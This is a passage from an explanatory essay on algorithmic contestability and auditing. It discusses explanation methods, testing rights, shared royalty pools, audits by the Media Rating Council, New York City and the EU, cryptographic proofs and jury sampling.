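| None | 1 | 10 | 17 |

Challengers with access won 101 of 109 decided cases, and those without it won 1 of 11. The quality of the explanation made almost no difference. Challengers with access won 94% of the time whether they had received a detailed explanation or none. All four challenges made with a detailed explanation but no access failed.

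Stewart doesn't claim that access caused the wins. Lawyers turn away people who can't prove anything, and someone with a strong case is more likely both to get the evidence and to win. Stewart also coded every case alone, and the coding rule may have produced part of the result. Stewart counted borderline cases as having partial access if the challengers could make a specific, testable claim, and as having none if they could only complain of bias in general. People with specific claims would probably win more often regardless of access.

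The cases also differ greatly. The successes include Facebook's $650 million settlement over facial recognition and a hiring tool that Amazon abandoned after an audit, and neither reversed a decision about a particular person. The losses without access include three cases in which Uber and Lyft drivers faced arbitration clauses, which could have defeated them whatever evidence they had. Stewart's full list also shows 13 losses without access, not 10, though still only one success, in which California reversed mass lockouts from its benefits system after a public outcry.

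All six cases that challengers lost despite having full access were lawsuits against online platforms. Stewart attributes the losses to Section 230, an American law that largely protects platforms from liability for what their users post, and concludes that a challenger needs both evidence and a law that recognises the claim. Six cases are too few to prove much, and *Twitter v. Taamneh* is a poor example because the Supreme Court decided it under anti-terrorism law, before the company had to hand over its records.

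RBX's case against Spotify ended at the same stage, because the judge found that Spotify had no duty to protect him from bots. A right to see evidence before suing might have helped him measure his loss, but it wouldn't have given Spotify that duty.

### What makes a decision contestable

A person who contests a decision, unlike one who seeks recourse, thinks it was wrong. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, define "wrong" by the decision-maker's own aims. Their definition compares three decisions, which in Ana's case are:

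- The decision that fits the facts, which is to keep the plays if people really listened.
- The decision that the evidence supports, which is to keep them if *p*(*x*) > τ. Here *x* is the true data about the plays, *p*(*x*) is the real probability that plays with such data are genuine, and τ is the probability the service requires, say 50%.
- The decision that the service made, which was to keep them if *p̂*(*x̃*) > τ. Here *x̃* is the data on file and *p̂* is the filter's estimate.

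The service's decision is *normatively contestable* if it differs from the decision that fits the facts, and *epistemically contestable* if it differs from the decision the evidence supports.

Suppose the filter gave Ana's plays a 20% chance of being genuine. The decision is epistemically contestable if the service mistakenly recorded her 5,000 listeners as 50 and the correct data would have given 80%. It is also epistemically contestable if the data were right but the filter was badly calibrated, and 60% of plays like hers are genuine.

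But the data and the estimate might both be right, with only 20% of such plays coming from people. In that case the evidence supported the rejection, but Ana could still argue that it was unfair because her listeners were real. To show that they were real, she would need a fact that the filter didn't use, for example that a parenting magazine had recommended her album that month.

The definition doesn't cover objections to the decision-maker's aims. If Ana thinks the service should keep every play with at least a 10% chance of being genuine, she is disputing its policy, and she could be right even if the service applied that policy perfectly.

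### Why the usual tools fall short

Freiesleben and colleagues prove that three popular explanation tools can reveal mistakes about cases similar to Ana's, but can't establish a mistake about hers, even if her common sense is correct.

In a *counterfactual explanation*, the service might tell Ana that it would have kept the plays if they had stopped at 5 a.m. instead of 6 a.m. She could reply that an hour shouldn't matter. If she is right, the service is wrong about one of the two cases, but the mistake might be keeping plays that stop at 5.

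*LIME* fits a simple formula to the model's results for cases similar to the person's, to show which facts raise or lower the score. Suppose it showed that having more listeners made Ana's plays look less genuine. The filter would probably be making a mistake about plays like hers, but correcting it might raise her estimate only from 20% to 30%, which is still too low.

An *anchor* is a rule that almost always determines the model's result for similar cases. For example, the filter might reject 95% of plays in which one track repeats all night. Ana may know that accounts with years of varied listening belong to real people. If more than 5% of those all-night plays come from such accounts, the filter must have wrongly rejected some of them, though not necessarily hers.

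These tools, especially counterfactual explanations, are better suited to recourse than to contestation. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, point out that the two usually need different counterfactuals. Useful advice covers only what a person can change, so it leaves out race and age. But a rejected applicant who learns that she would have got an interview if she had been white could need nothing more to demand a review.

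Huang and Grote also distinguish evidence sufficient to start a review from evidence sufficient to overturn a decision. For starting a review, the three tools are more useful than Freiesleben and colleagues' proofs suggest. If the filter makes mistakes about plays like Ana's, a clerk has a good reason to look at hers, though not yet to pay her.

### Evidence that can reverse a decision

Freiesleben and colleagues identify three kinds of evidence that could justify reversing a decision. The simplest is a mistake in the data, like the stranger's late payment in Ana's credit record. Huang and Grote think that showing people their records catches such mistakes more reliably than counterfactual explanations do.

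Disagreement between equally good models can also support a challenge. Suppose the service could have built 100 equally accurate filters from the same data, differing only in arbitrary settings, and 30 of them would have kept Ana's plays. At least 30 of the filters are wrong about her plays, whichever answer is right. Her rejection therefore depended partly on luck, though this doesn't mean it has a 30% chance of being wrong. That is a good reason for a person to review the case, but a weak reason to restore the plays automatically.

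The third kind is a relevant fact that the model left out, such as the magazine's recommendation. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that extra facts would not, on average, cause perfectly accurate models to make more wrong decisions. But Ana's filter cannot take the recommendation into account, so she would have to convince a person.

The service could give Ana a usable explanation in a few lines. It could tell her that it rejected 30,000 plays that 50 accounts made between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m., and that it restores plays if the account data are wrong or an outside event explains the listening. If her own statistics showed 5,000 listeners, she would know what to dispute. Bot operators would learn little they couldn't have guessed.

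### Choosing among true explanations

Different methods often explain the same result differently, so a person's idea of what to dispute depends on which explanation she gets. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), Krishna and colleagues used four tasks to compare six methods that rank the facts behind a prediction by importance. The median correlation between two methods' rankings of the same prediction was below 0.5.

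Changing the model can change the explanation even if the decision stays the same. Thackshanaramana (2026), in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, made 93,510 comparisons between models that gave the same predictions, using 24 datasets. In 35.4% of them, the correlation between the two models' rankings of reasons was below 0.5. Models of the same type mostly agreed, but decision trees often disagreed with simple linear formulas. In one example, both types rated a defendant as high-risk, the tree mainly because of earlier convictions and the linear formula mainly because of age. Each explanation can be right about its own model, but a defendant told about convictions will check his criminal record, while one told about age may ask whether a court should use it at all.

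A company can also pick whichever true explanation suits it, as Ana's lender could. Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, imagine a lender refusing a 30-year-old woman with a temporary job and an income of €25,000. She would have needed at least two changes to get the loan, and the only pair that would have worked is being a man and earning €3,000 more. To hide the role of gender, the lender can instead tell her that she would have got the loan if she had a permanent job, earned €1,000 more and were a year older.

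That explanation involves three changes, so it breaks a rule of reporting the fewest changes. But the lender can claim that its rule was to report the smallest overall change, with every fact put on a common scale. By that measure the explanation without gender has a slightly smaller distance, 1.025 against 1.044. Both rules are standard, and the lender can pick one after seeing the results. Hinns and colleagues found such selection very hard to detect, even for an auditor who knows the whole procedure. They recommend fixing and standardising the procedure in advance.

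A lender may also have discretion when its explanation is meant as helpful advice. In *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2019), Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan note that a lender who tells an applicant how to get a loan has to decide which interest rate the advice should aim for, and could choose the one that earns the lender the most.

In *Explanation Hacking* (2024), Sullivan and Kasirzadeh argue that explanations should help people understand decisions, not just tell them what to do next. Huang and Grote reply that giving the main reason may not be enough, because an applicant should also be able to contest a minor reason, such as race, if it changed the result. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022) argues that a company whose interests conflict with the applicant's has enough freedom to produce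 explanations that nobody can contest.

### Letting people ask the questions

Stewart proposes letting the affected person choose what to test. An applicant rejected by an algorithm could submit altered versions of her application and see how the score changed. She would have 30 days to ask for access and could run 50 tests on the version of the system that scored her, without seeing its internal workings.

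In Stewart's example, a hiring program scores Maria, a 58-year-old engineer, at 0.42 when she needs 0.60. She changes her graduation year from 1991 to 2011, and the score rises to 0.71. The employer doesn't have to hire her, but it has to justify the difference. If the employer has deleted the old version of the program, it starts the appeal at a disadvantage.

Huang and Grote propose something similar. Freiesleben and colleagues would let people test whether correcting their data changes the result, and they think European data protection law arguably already gives people this right. So far, though, the Court of Justice has required companies to explain the procedure they actually applied, not to let people test it.

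Testing could be expensive. Stewart expects few people to use the right, because only about 4% of American borrowers dispute their credit reports each year. He estimates that handling such a dispute costs $5 to $10. That cost is reasonable for a refused mortgage, but it is more than many musicians would lose from a few rejected plays. Some searches would also take many tests. Huang and Grote note that a program might treat white applicants and men fairly but still favour white men, so testing each characteristic separately isn't enough. Six yes-or-no characteristics have 63 combinations, more than the 50 tests can cover.

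Tests could also help people cheat. Stewart calculates that 50 tests would cover less than 1% of the possibilities in a typical system, but a cheat only needs to find a fact that is easy to fake. By halving the range each time, a cheat could find a cutoff on a scale from 0 to 100 in seven tests, so 50 tests would be enough for seven such facts. A group could pool its tests and learn more.

For fraud detection, Stewart would therefore let only licensed representatives run the tests, so Ana would need one. The tests would show which patterns the filter treats as fake, but she would still need the service's account records to find out whether her listeners were people.

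Privacy is another reason to limit testing, because someone with enough answers could reconstruct a model or infer things about the people whose data trained it. But Huang and Grote note that a tighter limit also makes it harder for honest people to find errors.

Many people wouldn't know what to test. Kyle Behm, who lost job offers because of a personality test, might not have connected the test with his bipolar disorder. Stewart proposes running a standard set of tests automatically when someone asks for them, while Huang and Grote propose case workers to help people choose the tests.

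Companies could also follow the rules without changing anything. An employer could set up a testing page and answer every complaint with the same stock justification. It could also program its system to treat test applications more fairly than real ones, as some carmakers did with emissions tests. Stewart proposes unannounced checks by regulators, and logs that show whether the system handles tests differently. These measures might catch rigged tests, but they wouldn't make the employer take Maria's appeal seriously.

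### When a correction costs somebody else

In a ranking or a shared pool, unlike in most lending, one person's gain is another's loss, which complicates recourse. *Setting the Right Expectations* (2023) points out that if there are only *k* places, the pass mark is the *k*th-best score. Suppose five people score 80, 75, 70, 65 and 60, and there are two places. The organiser tells the bottom three to reach the pass mark of 75. If they all do, four people are tied for the second place and three of them will miss out, possibly including the person who originally scored 75.

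*Your Recourse, My Loss?* (2025) finds the same problem when several organisations have limited capacity. *Algorithmic Recourse Under Competition* (Jabbari, 2026) proposes that the organiser predict the new pass mark, set people's targets accordingly, and perhaps advise only some of them to try. In experiments, individual targets could get more of the rejected people accepted, but required more effort from them. The organiser would also have more power, because when the number of places is fixed, choosing whom to advise partly determines who gets in.

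A person who contests a result is asking for something that was already hers. Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe are the only musicians sharing a pool of $1,000, and the service restores Ana's 30,000 plays:

| | Plays counted at first | First payment | Payment after Ana's appeal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ana | 70,000 | $350.00 | $434.78 |
| Ben | 50,000 | $250.00 | $217.39 |
| Chloe | 80,000 | $400.00 | $347.83 |

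If Ana's plays were real, Ben and Chloe were never entitled to the extra $84.78, so their loss is no reason to refuse her. But if the clerk restores fake plays by mistake, Ben and Chloe lose money without being consulted. In a pool with millions of musicians, each would lose too little to object, so somebody would have to argue on their behalf.

If the service has already paid everyone, it could take the money back from Ben and Chloe, or hold back part of every month's pool for corrections. It could also pay Ana from its own money, which would give it a reason to avoid mistakes but also a reason to reject appeals. A search engine doesn't have these options when it restores a wrongly demoted site, because it has to move other sites down.

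The correction also depends on the kind of mistake. If the service recorded the wrong number of accounts for Ana, only her plays need correcting. If its filter misjudges lullabies in general, other lullaby singers have lost plays too. If it restored plays only for those who appealed, the singers who didn't appeal would lose twice, once when the filter rejected their plays and again when the corrections shrank their share of the pool. To be fair to them, the service would have to recalculate the month for everyone.

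## How can an outsider check a measure that stays secret?

An outsider can check a secret measure by sending it test cases, inspecting it under a promise of confidentiality, comparing it with a separate count, or asking a jury to judge a sample of its results. The operator can also use cryptography to prove that it followed a rule without revealing the rule. Most audits show only whether a company did what it said it would. Few test whether its numbers measure what the company says they measure, and fewer still consider whether the resulting payments are fair.

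### Three questions about one payment

Suppose the site that pays Ana, Ben and Chloe by the click hires an auditor. The auditor could ask whether the site applied its rule as stated, whether clicks are a good measure of usefulness, or whether it is fair to pay in proportion to usefulness. The site could do well on one question and badly on another. It could count every click and pay each writer correctly while teasing headlines attract most of the clicks. It could also measure usefulness perfectly but split the whole pool between the top two writers, and Chloe could still object to getting nothing.

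The questions also need different evidence. The formula, the data and the payment records show whether the site followed its rule. The auditor needs outside evidence, such as a survey of readers, to find out whether clicks track usefulness. No record can settle whether the split is fair, because people can agree on every fact and still disagree about fairness. An auditor can still report who gains and who loses.

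Three audit systems have a public record long enough to judge:

| | American audience ratings | New York hiring software | Large platforms in the EU |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who chooses the auditor | An industry council | The employer | The platform |
| Who pays | The ratings company | The employer | The platform |
| What the auditor examines | Methods, samples, meters and calculations | Results by sex and race | Documents, interviews, samples of systems |
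| What the public sees | The decision | The results, if the employer posts them | A report, sometimes with redactions |
| What the audit mainly tests | Whether the company follows its methods and industry standards | Whether some groups do worse | Whether the platform meets its legal duties |

### Inspection in confidence

A company can let an inspector see its code, weights and data in confidence and recalculate a sample of payments. A random sample of 300 will probably reveal a common fault but miss a rare one. If 1% of payments are wrong, the chance of finding at least one is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. If a fraud filter misjudges only lullabies, and one payment in 10,000 is wrong, the chance drops to 3%. To find the fault, the inspector would have to know that lullabies were a problem and sample them separately.

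The American audience ratings industry has used this method since the 1960s. Companies such as Nielsen estimate how many people watch a programme, and advertisers pay based on those estimates. At $20 per thousand viewers, an advert seen by 5 million people costs $100,000, so a 10% undercount costs the network $10,000.

After Congress held hearings on the accuracy of audience ratings in 1963 and 1964, the industry set up what is now the Media Rating Council (MRC). *Written Testimony of George W. Ivie* (2009) describes how it works. Broadcasters, publishers, advertisers and agencies can join, but ratings companies can't. An accounting firm audits each ratings service every year and writes a report of up to 400 pages. A committee of members reads the report and votes, and then the full board decides whether to accredit the service.

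The ratings company pays for the audit, which can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars for a large operation, according to *Explaining Media Rating Council* (Rijo, 2026). But only the Media Rating Council may choose and hire the accountants, under its *Engagement of Independent CPAs* (2008). Networks generally benefit from high counts and advertisers from low ones, and both can read the audit report, which makes it harder for either to get an inaccurate count approved.

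Members sign a confidentiality agreement, and the public learns only whether the council accredited the service. In return, the ratings company must tell its customers its methods, response rates and any errors in published figures. A network can therefore learn more about how Nielsen counts than a musician can learn about how Spotify does.

### When an accredited count goes wrong

Nielsen lost accreditation for its national television ratings in 2021 after admitting that it had undercounted audiences during the pandemic. It regained accreditation 19 months later, according to Marketing Brew's *Nielsen’s national TV ratings service reaccredited after 19-month suspension* (2023). During the suspension, S&P Global Market Intelligence reported a consensus that Nielsen's data would still be a major part of the coming advertising negotiations. Losing accreditation does little to a company whose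 customers have no better alternative.

In January 2025 the Media Rating Council (MRC) accredited a new Nielsen service that combines a panel of households with data from set-top boxes and smart televisions. Over the next six months, the service's count of viewing by people aged 25 to 54 was on average more than 10% lower than a year earlier. *MRC Releases Update on the MRC-Accredited Nielsen National Big Data + Panel* (2026) explains that this and other odd results, including gaps between the combined figures and those from the panel alone, led the MRC to demand four changes. Nielsen had to work out more accurately who was watching, simplify its weighting, recruit more people from underrepresented groups, and use an independent source for its estimates of the viewing equipment people have at home.

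The independent source matters because Nielsen scales its panel up to represent the whole country. If half the panel's homes have cable but only 40% of American homes do, Nielsen should count each cable home as 0.8 of a home. If it wrongly believes the national figure is 50%, it will count each one in full, and an auditor who repeats the calculation will get the same wrong answer. Only a separate survey can reveal the mistake. Nielsen began using one in February 2026, and the MRC had audited and accredited that survey too.

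Nielsen planned to change its modelling and weighting in April 2026 but moved the changes to 31 August after its customers asked for more time. In its *MRC Releases Nielsen National Big Data + Panel May 2026 Status Update*, the MRC called the delay reasonable, left the accreditation in place and said it planned no further public updates. In August, Seitz (2026) reported in *Nielsen Changes How It Captures Co-Viewing and Demographic Details* that Nielsen was about to change its methods for the new television season. The audit led to better methods, but the service kept its accreditation for more than a year after the MRC first noticed the unusual results. Neither of the MRC's two updates mentions compensation for adverts sold on the old counts.

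The council has been tougher on local radio. In October 2026 it announced that between July and September it had revoked accreditation for Nielsen's portable meters in Baltimore, Jacksonville, Philadelphia and Pittsburgh, and denied it in 18 other markets, according to *MRC Yanks PPM Accreditation From Four Markets* (Jacobson, 2026). MediaPost's *MRC Revokes, Denies Nearly Two Dozen Nielsen PPM Markets* (2026) notes that the same meters now help Nielsen estimate how many people watch national television together.

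A year earlier, the council had revoked accreditation in seven markets where Nielsen uses listening diaries. The council gave no reason, and Nielsen replied that its measurement "remains the currency", according to Radio Ink's *MRC Revokes Nielsen Audio Accreditation in Seven Markets*. A small station in those markets that wasn't a council member had no way to learn whether the diaries overstated or understated its audience.

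Accreditation is also voluntary. Meta's brand safety controls, which are meant to keep adverts away from harmful posts, lost accreditation in 2025 because Meta withdrew from the process (Media Rating Council, 2025). *VideoAmp Withdrawn from Accreditation, MRC Confirms* (Daily Research News Online, July 2026) reported that the ratings company VideoAmp had also left and that Nielsen had withdrawn its Nielsen One Ads service. Both may return, but a system that companies can leave before an unfavourable decision protects outsiders less than its list of accredited products suggests.

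### New York's bias audits

Since July 2023, New York City has required employers that use automated tools for hiring or promotion to have an independent auditor test the tools every year for race and sex bias. Employers must post the results and tell applicants about the tools.

The main test is the *impact ratio*, a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If a tool selects 50% of men and 36% of women, the ratio for women is 0.72. American regulators often treat a ratio below 0.80 as a warning sign, but the city's law doesn't require a tool to reach 0.80.

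These audits measure one narrow part of fairness and don't test whether the tool identifies good workers. With enough applicants, a tool that picked people at random would have an impact ratio close to 1, so it would do very well in an audit. A personality test that rejected most people with bipolar disorder, as the one Kyle Behm took may have done, could do just as well, because the audit law covers only race and sex.

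For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found only 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. They couldn't tell how many of the other employers used a tool covered by the law. This uncertainty is a flaw, because an applicant who finds no report can't tell whether the employer has broken the law or doesn't use such a tool.

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law "ineffective", citing badly handled complaints and inaccurate compliance reviews (DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026)). AI Audits USA's *Local Law 144 statistics* reports that the city had found one problem among 32 companies, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible violations in the same group. DCI Consulting, a firm that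 carries out bias audits, reports in its post *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the city has since promised to improve.

### Europe's platform audits

The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms and search engines, including Google Search, to have an independent audit every year. If the result isn't positive, the company has to act on the auditor's recommendations (*The EU Digital Services Act*, 2025).

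Compact (2026) reports that the first auditors examined 19 services in 2024, and that every report except Wikipedia's included negative conclusions. KPMG (2026), which carries out some of these audits, found that the share of positive opinions rose from 72% in the first year to 79% in the second, while the share of negative ones fell from 11% to 6%.

The platforms may have improved, but they also choose their auditors. The first auditor of X, formerly Twitter, was FTI Consulting, which was more critical than other firms. X then replaced it with BDO. *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025) argues that X did this instead of working on FTI's recommendations. Replacing a critical auditor gives other audit firms a reason to be less critical if they want to keep their clients. The MRC's rule that only the council hires the accountants stops a company from doing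 this, although the company can still leave.

The audits also tested little of what the software does. DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) criticises them for limited testing and for auditors' reluctance to form opinions on recommender systems. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) examines the first reports on YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. The auditors followed a standard that grew out of financial auditing. They read documents, interviewed managers, watched staff at work and repeated some procedures themselves.

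Checking a company's procedures suits an accounts department, where a control that works today will probably work tomorrow. But a recommendation system responds differently to each user and keeps changing. An auditor can confirm that a company has a policy and that its staff follow it, but still not know what users see and have little evidence of whether the system does what the company claims.

### Test cases from outside

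Solarova and colleagues propose that auditors also create simulated users and watch how the system treats them. They cite research on TikTok, which tells users why it recommended a video. Of the videos TikTok showed to accounts that had never posted a comment, 34% came with the explanation "You commented on similar videos". An auditor who checked only that TikTok gives explanations would have missed these false explanations.

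European law also bans adverts based on profiling children. To test whether a platform complies, an auditor could set up 200 accounts for imaginary 15-year-olds, have half of them watch football videos and the other half make-up videos, and compare the adverts. If 30% of the adverts shown to the football accounts were for sports goods, against 10% for the others, the auditor would have reason to question the platform. The auditor still wouldn't know the cause, because an advertiser might have chosen to appear next to football videos without anyone profiling the child.

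Solarova and colleagues also cite evidence that small choices, such as how long each simulated user stays online, can change the conclusion. Outside tests are hard for a company to refuse because they need no access to its records, but a company that recognises the test accounts can treat them better than real ones.

Musicians could use a similar test on streaming counts. Suppose Ana uploads a track without announcing it, and 200 volunteers each play it ten times over a month and keep a record. Her statement should show about 2,000 plays. If it shows 1,700, the service has lost or rejected 15% of them. But people who play a track on request look much like the paid listeners a fraud filter is meant to catch, so the missing plays wouldn't prove that the filter misjudges ordinary fans. Ana also can't learn from this test whether the service has counted other musicians' plays correctly, and her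 share depends on those too.

### Proving that a rule was followed

Cryptography can help with that last problem by letting an operator commit to a rule or a set of numbers in advance and later prove that it used them.

The simplest method is a *commitment*. In January the site that pays Ana, Ben and Chloe adds a long random number to the text of its formula, runs both through a standard program that turns them into a short code, and publishes the code. Nobody can work back from the code to the formula, and the random number stops outsiders from finding the formula by running likely guesses through the program until one matches. Changing a single character of the formula would produce a different code, so if the site shows the formula and the number to a court in December, the court can recalculate the code and confirm that this is the January formula.

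The code proves what the formula was, but not that the site paid anyone by it. A cleverer kind of commitment lets people check sums that they can't see. Suppose the three writers' scores are 5, 3 and 2. The site picks a secret random number for each writer, calculates 2^score × 3^random number, divides by 23 and publishes only the remainder:

| | Score | Random number | 2^score × 3^random number | Published remainder |
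| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ana | 5 | 4 | 2,592 | 16 |
| Ben | 3 | 2 | 72 | 3 |
| Chloe | 2 | 1 | 12 | 12 |
| Total | 10 | 7 | 2,239,488 | 1 |

The site privately tells Ben his score and random number, and he checks that they give his published remainder, 3. It also announces the totals of the scores and the random numbers, 10 and 7. Anyone can multiply the writers' published remainders, 16 × 3 × 12 = 576, and divide by 23, which leaves 1, the same as the remainder for the totals. Ben now knows that the site added up the same scores it committed to, so his share of 3/10 is correct, and he hasn't seen Ana's or Chloe's score. Dividing by 23 would give no protection in practice, because someone could try every possibility. Real systems use numbers far too large for that.

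If the site committed to each score and proved their sum, creators could check the total that their own score is divided by, which their logs don't show. But if a bug doubled Chloe's score to 4, the site would commit to 4, the total would be 12 instead of 10, and Ben would get $25 with a valid proof that the sum was right. The site could also invent a fourth writer and keep her share.

A *zero-knowledge proof* can cover more of the calculation. It shows that a result follows from a committed program and committed data without revealing either. Zcash, a cryptocurrency, uses these proofs so that strangers can confirm that a payment creates no new money, even though they can't see the amount. If Ben's site committed to the correct program, it couldn't produce a proof for payments from a faulty one, but it could still produce a proof if the bug was already in the program it committed to.

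The other limit is that producing a proof takes much more computing than the calculation itself, and can take thousands of times as much for general-purpose programs. At 10,000 times, proving one second of arithmetic would take just under three hours, which is manageable for a service that divides a royalty pool once a month. Proving a day of influence scoring on a large AI model would take 27 years of computer time. The company could spread the work over many machines, but it would still have to pay for all of it.

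However easy these proofs become to produce, they show only whether the company followed its rule. Britain's benefits system counted two monthly wages as one month's income, and it could have proved that every wrong payment followed its rules. The AI company in the Dartmouth test could also have proved that it followed its rule, even though it changed its model until the authors' share of the money shrank.

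### Asking a jury

When later events can't show what a work was worth, people can at least judge a sample of cases. Deep Funding tried this for the open-source software behind Ethereum, a blockchain network. It had to divide credit over more than 40,000 links between software projects, far too many for experts to assess, so jurors compared a sample of contributions in pairs, deciding, for example, whether one deserved twice as much credit as another. Machine-learning models then used their answers to estimate all the other shares.

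A jury can test a model that nobody understands, because jurors need only judge its results. This is one of the few ways to test whether a measure tracks what it is supposed to. Deep Funding's pilot collected too few judgements to tell. According to *The Legitimacy Engine*, an essay by someone who took part, it had about 600 data points after a year, and 64.5% of the comparisons had only one juror. The essay puts the margin of error at around ±11% and concludes that picking a winning model from such data was statistically meaningless. It doesn't show how it got that figure, and a simple poll of 600 yes-or-no answers would have a margin of only about ±4 points. But such a poll would need independent answers from well-chosen people, and Deep Funding found its jurors by nomination, invitation or application, which the essay says favoured insiders.

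Sending cases to a second juror would have shown how far to trust the jurors. An organiser can't tell a good jury from a bad one if only one person judges each case. If each juror answers a yes-or-no question correctly 80% of the time, independently of the others, two jurors will agree on 68% of cases. If each is right only 60% of the time, they will agree on 52%, barely more than the 50% expected by chance.

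The operator shouldn't choose which cases are checked, since it could pick easy ones. It could commit to all its scores first, and someone else could then draw a random sample.

The essay also argues that experts and software should only measure, and that people should decide what deserves reward. For the most contentious choices, such as the criteria for a funding round, it proposes a panel of 30 to 50 people, chosen by lot and paid for their time. Such a panel could consider whether the split is fair, a question most audits leave out. Its answer would carry more weight if the panel included people whose income depends on the rule.

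Jurors would be less help in checking AI music royalties. They can hear whether a generated song resembles one of Ana's, but in tests by Deng and colleagues, resemblance was barely related to influence. A jury could therefore decide whether Ana deserves payment for the resemblance, but not whether the software had measured her influence correctly.
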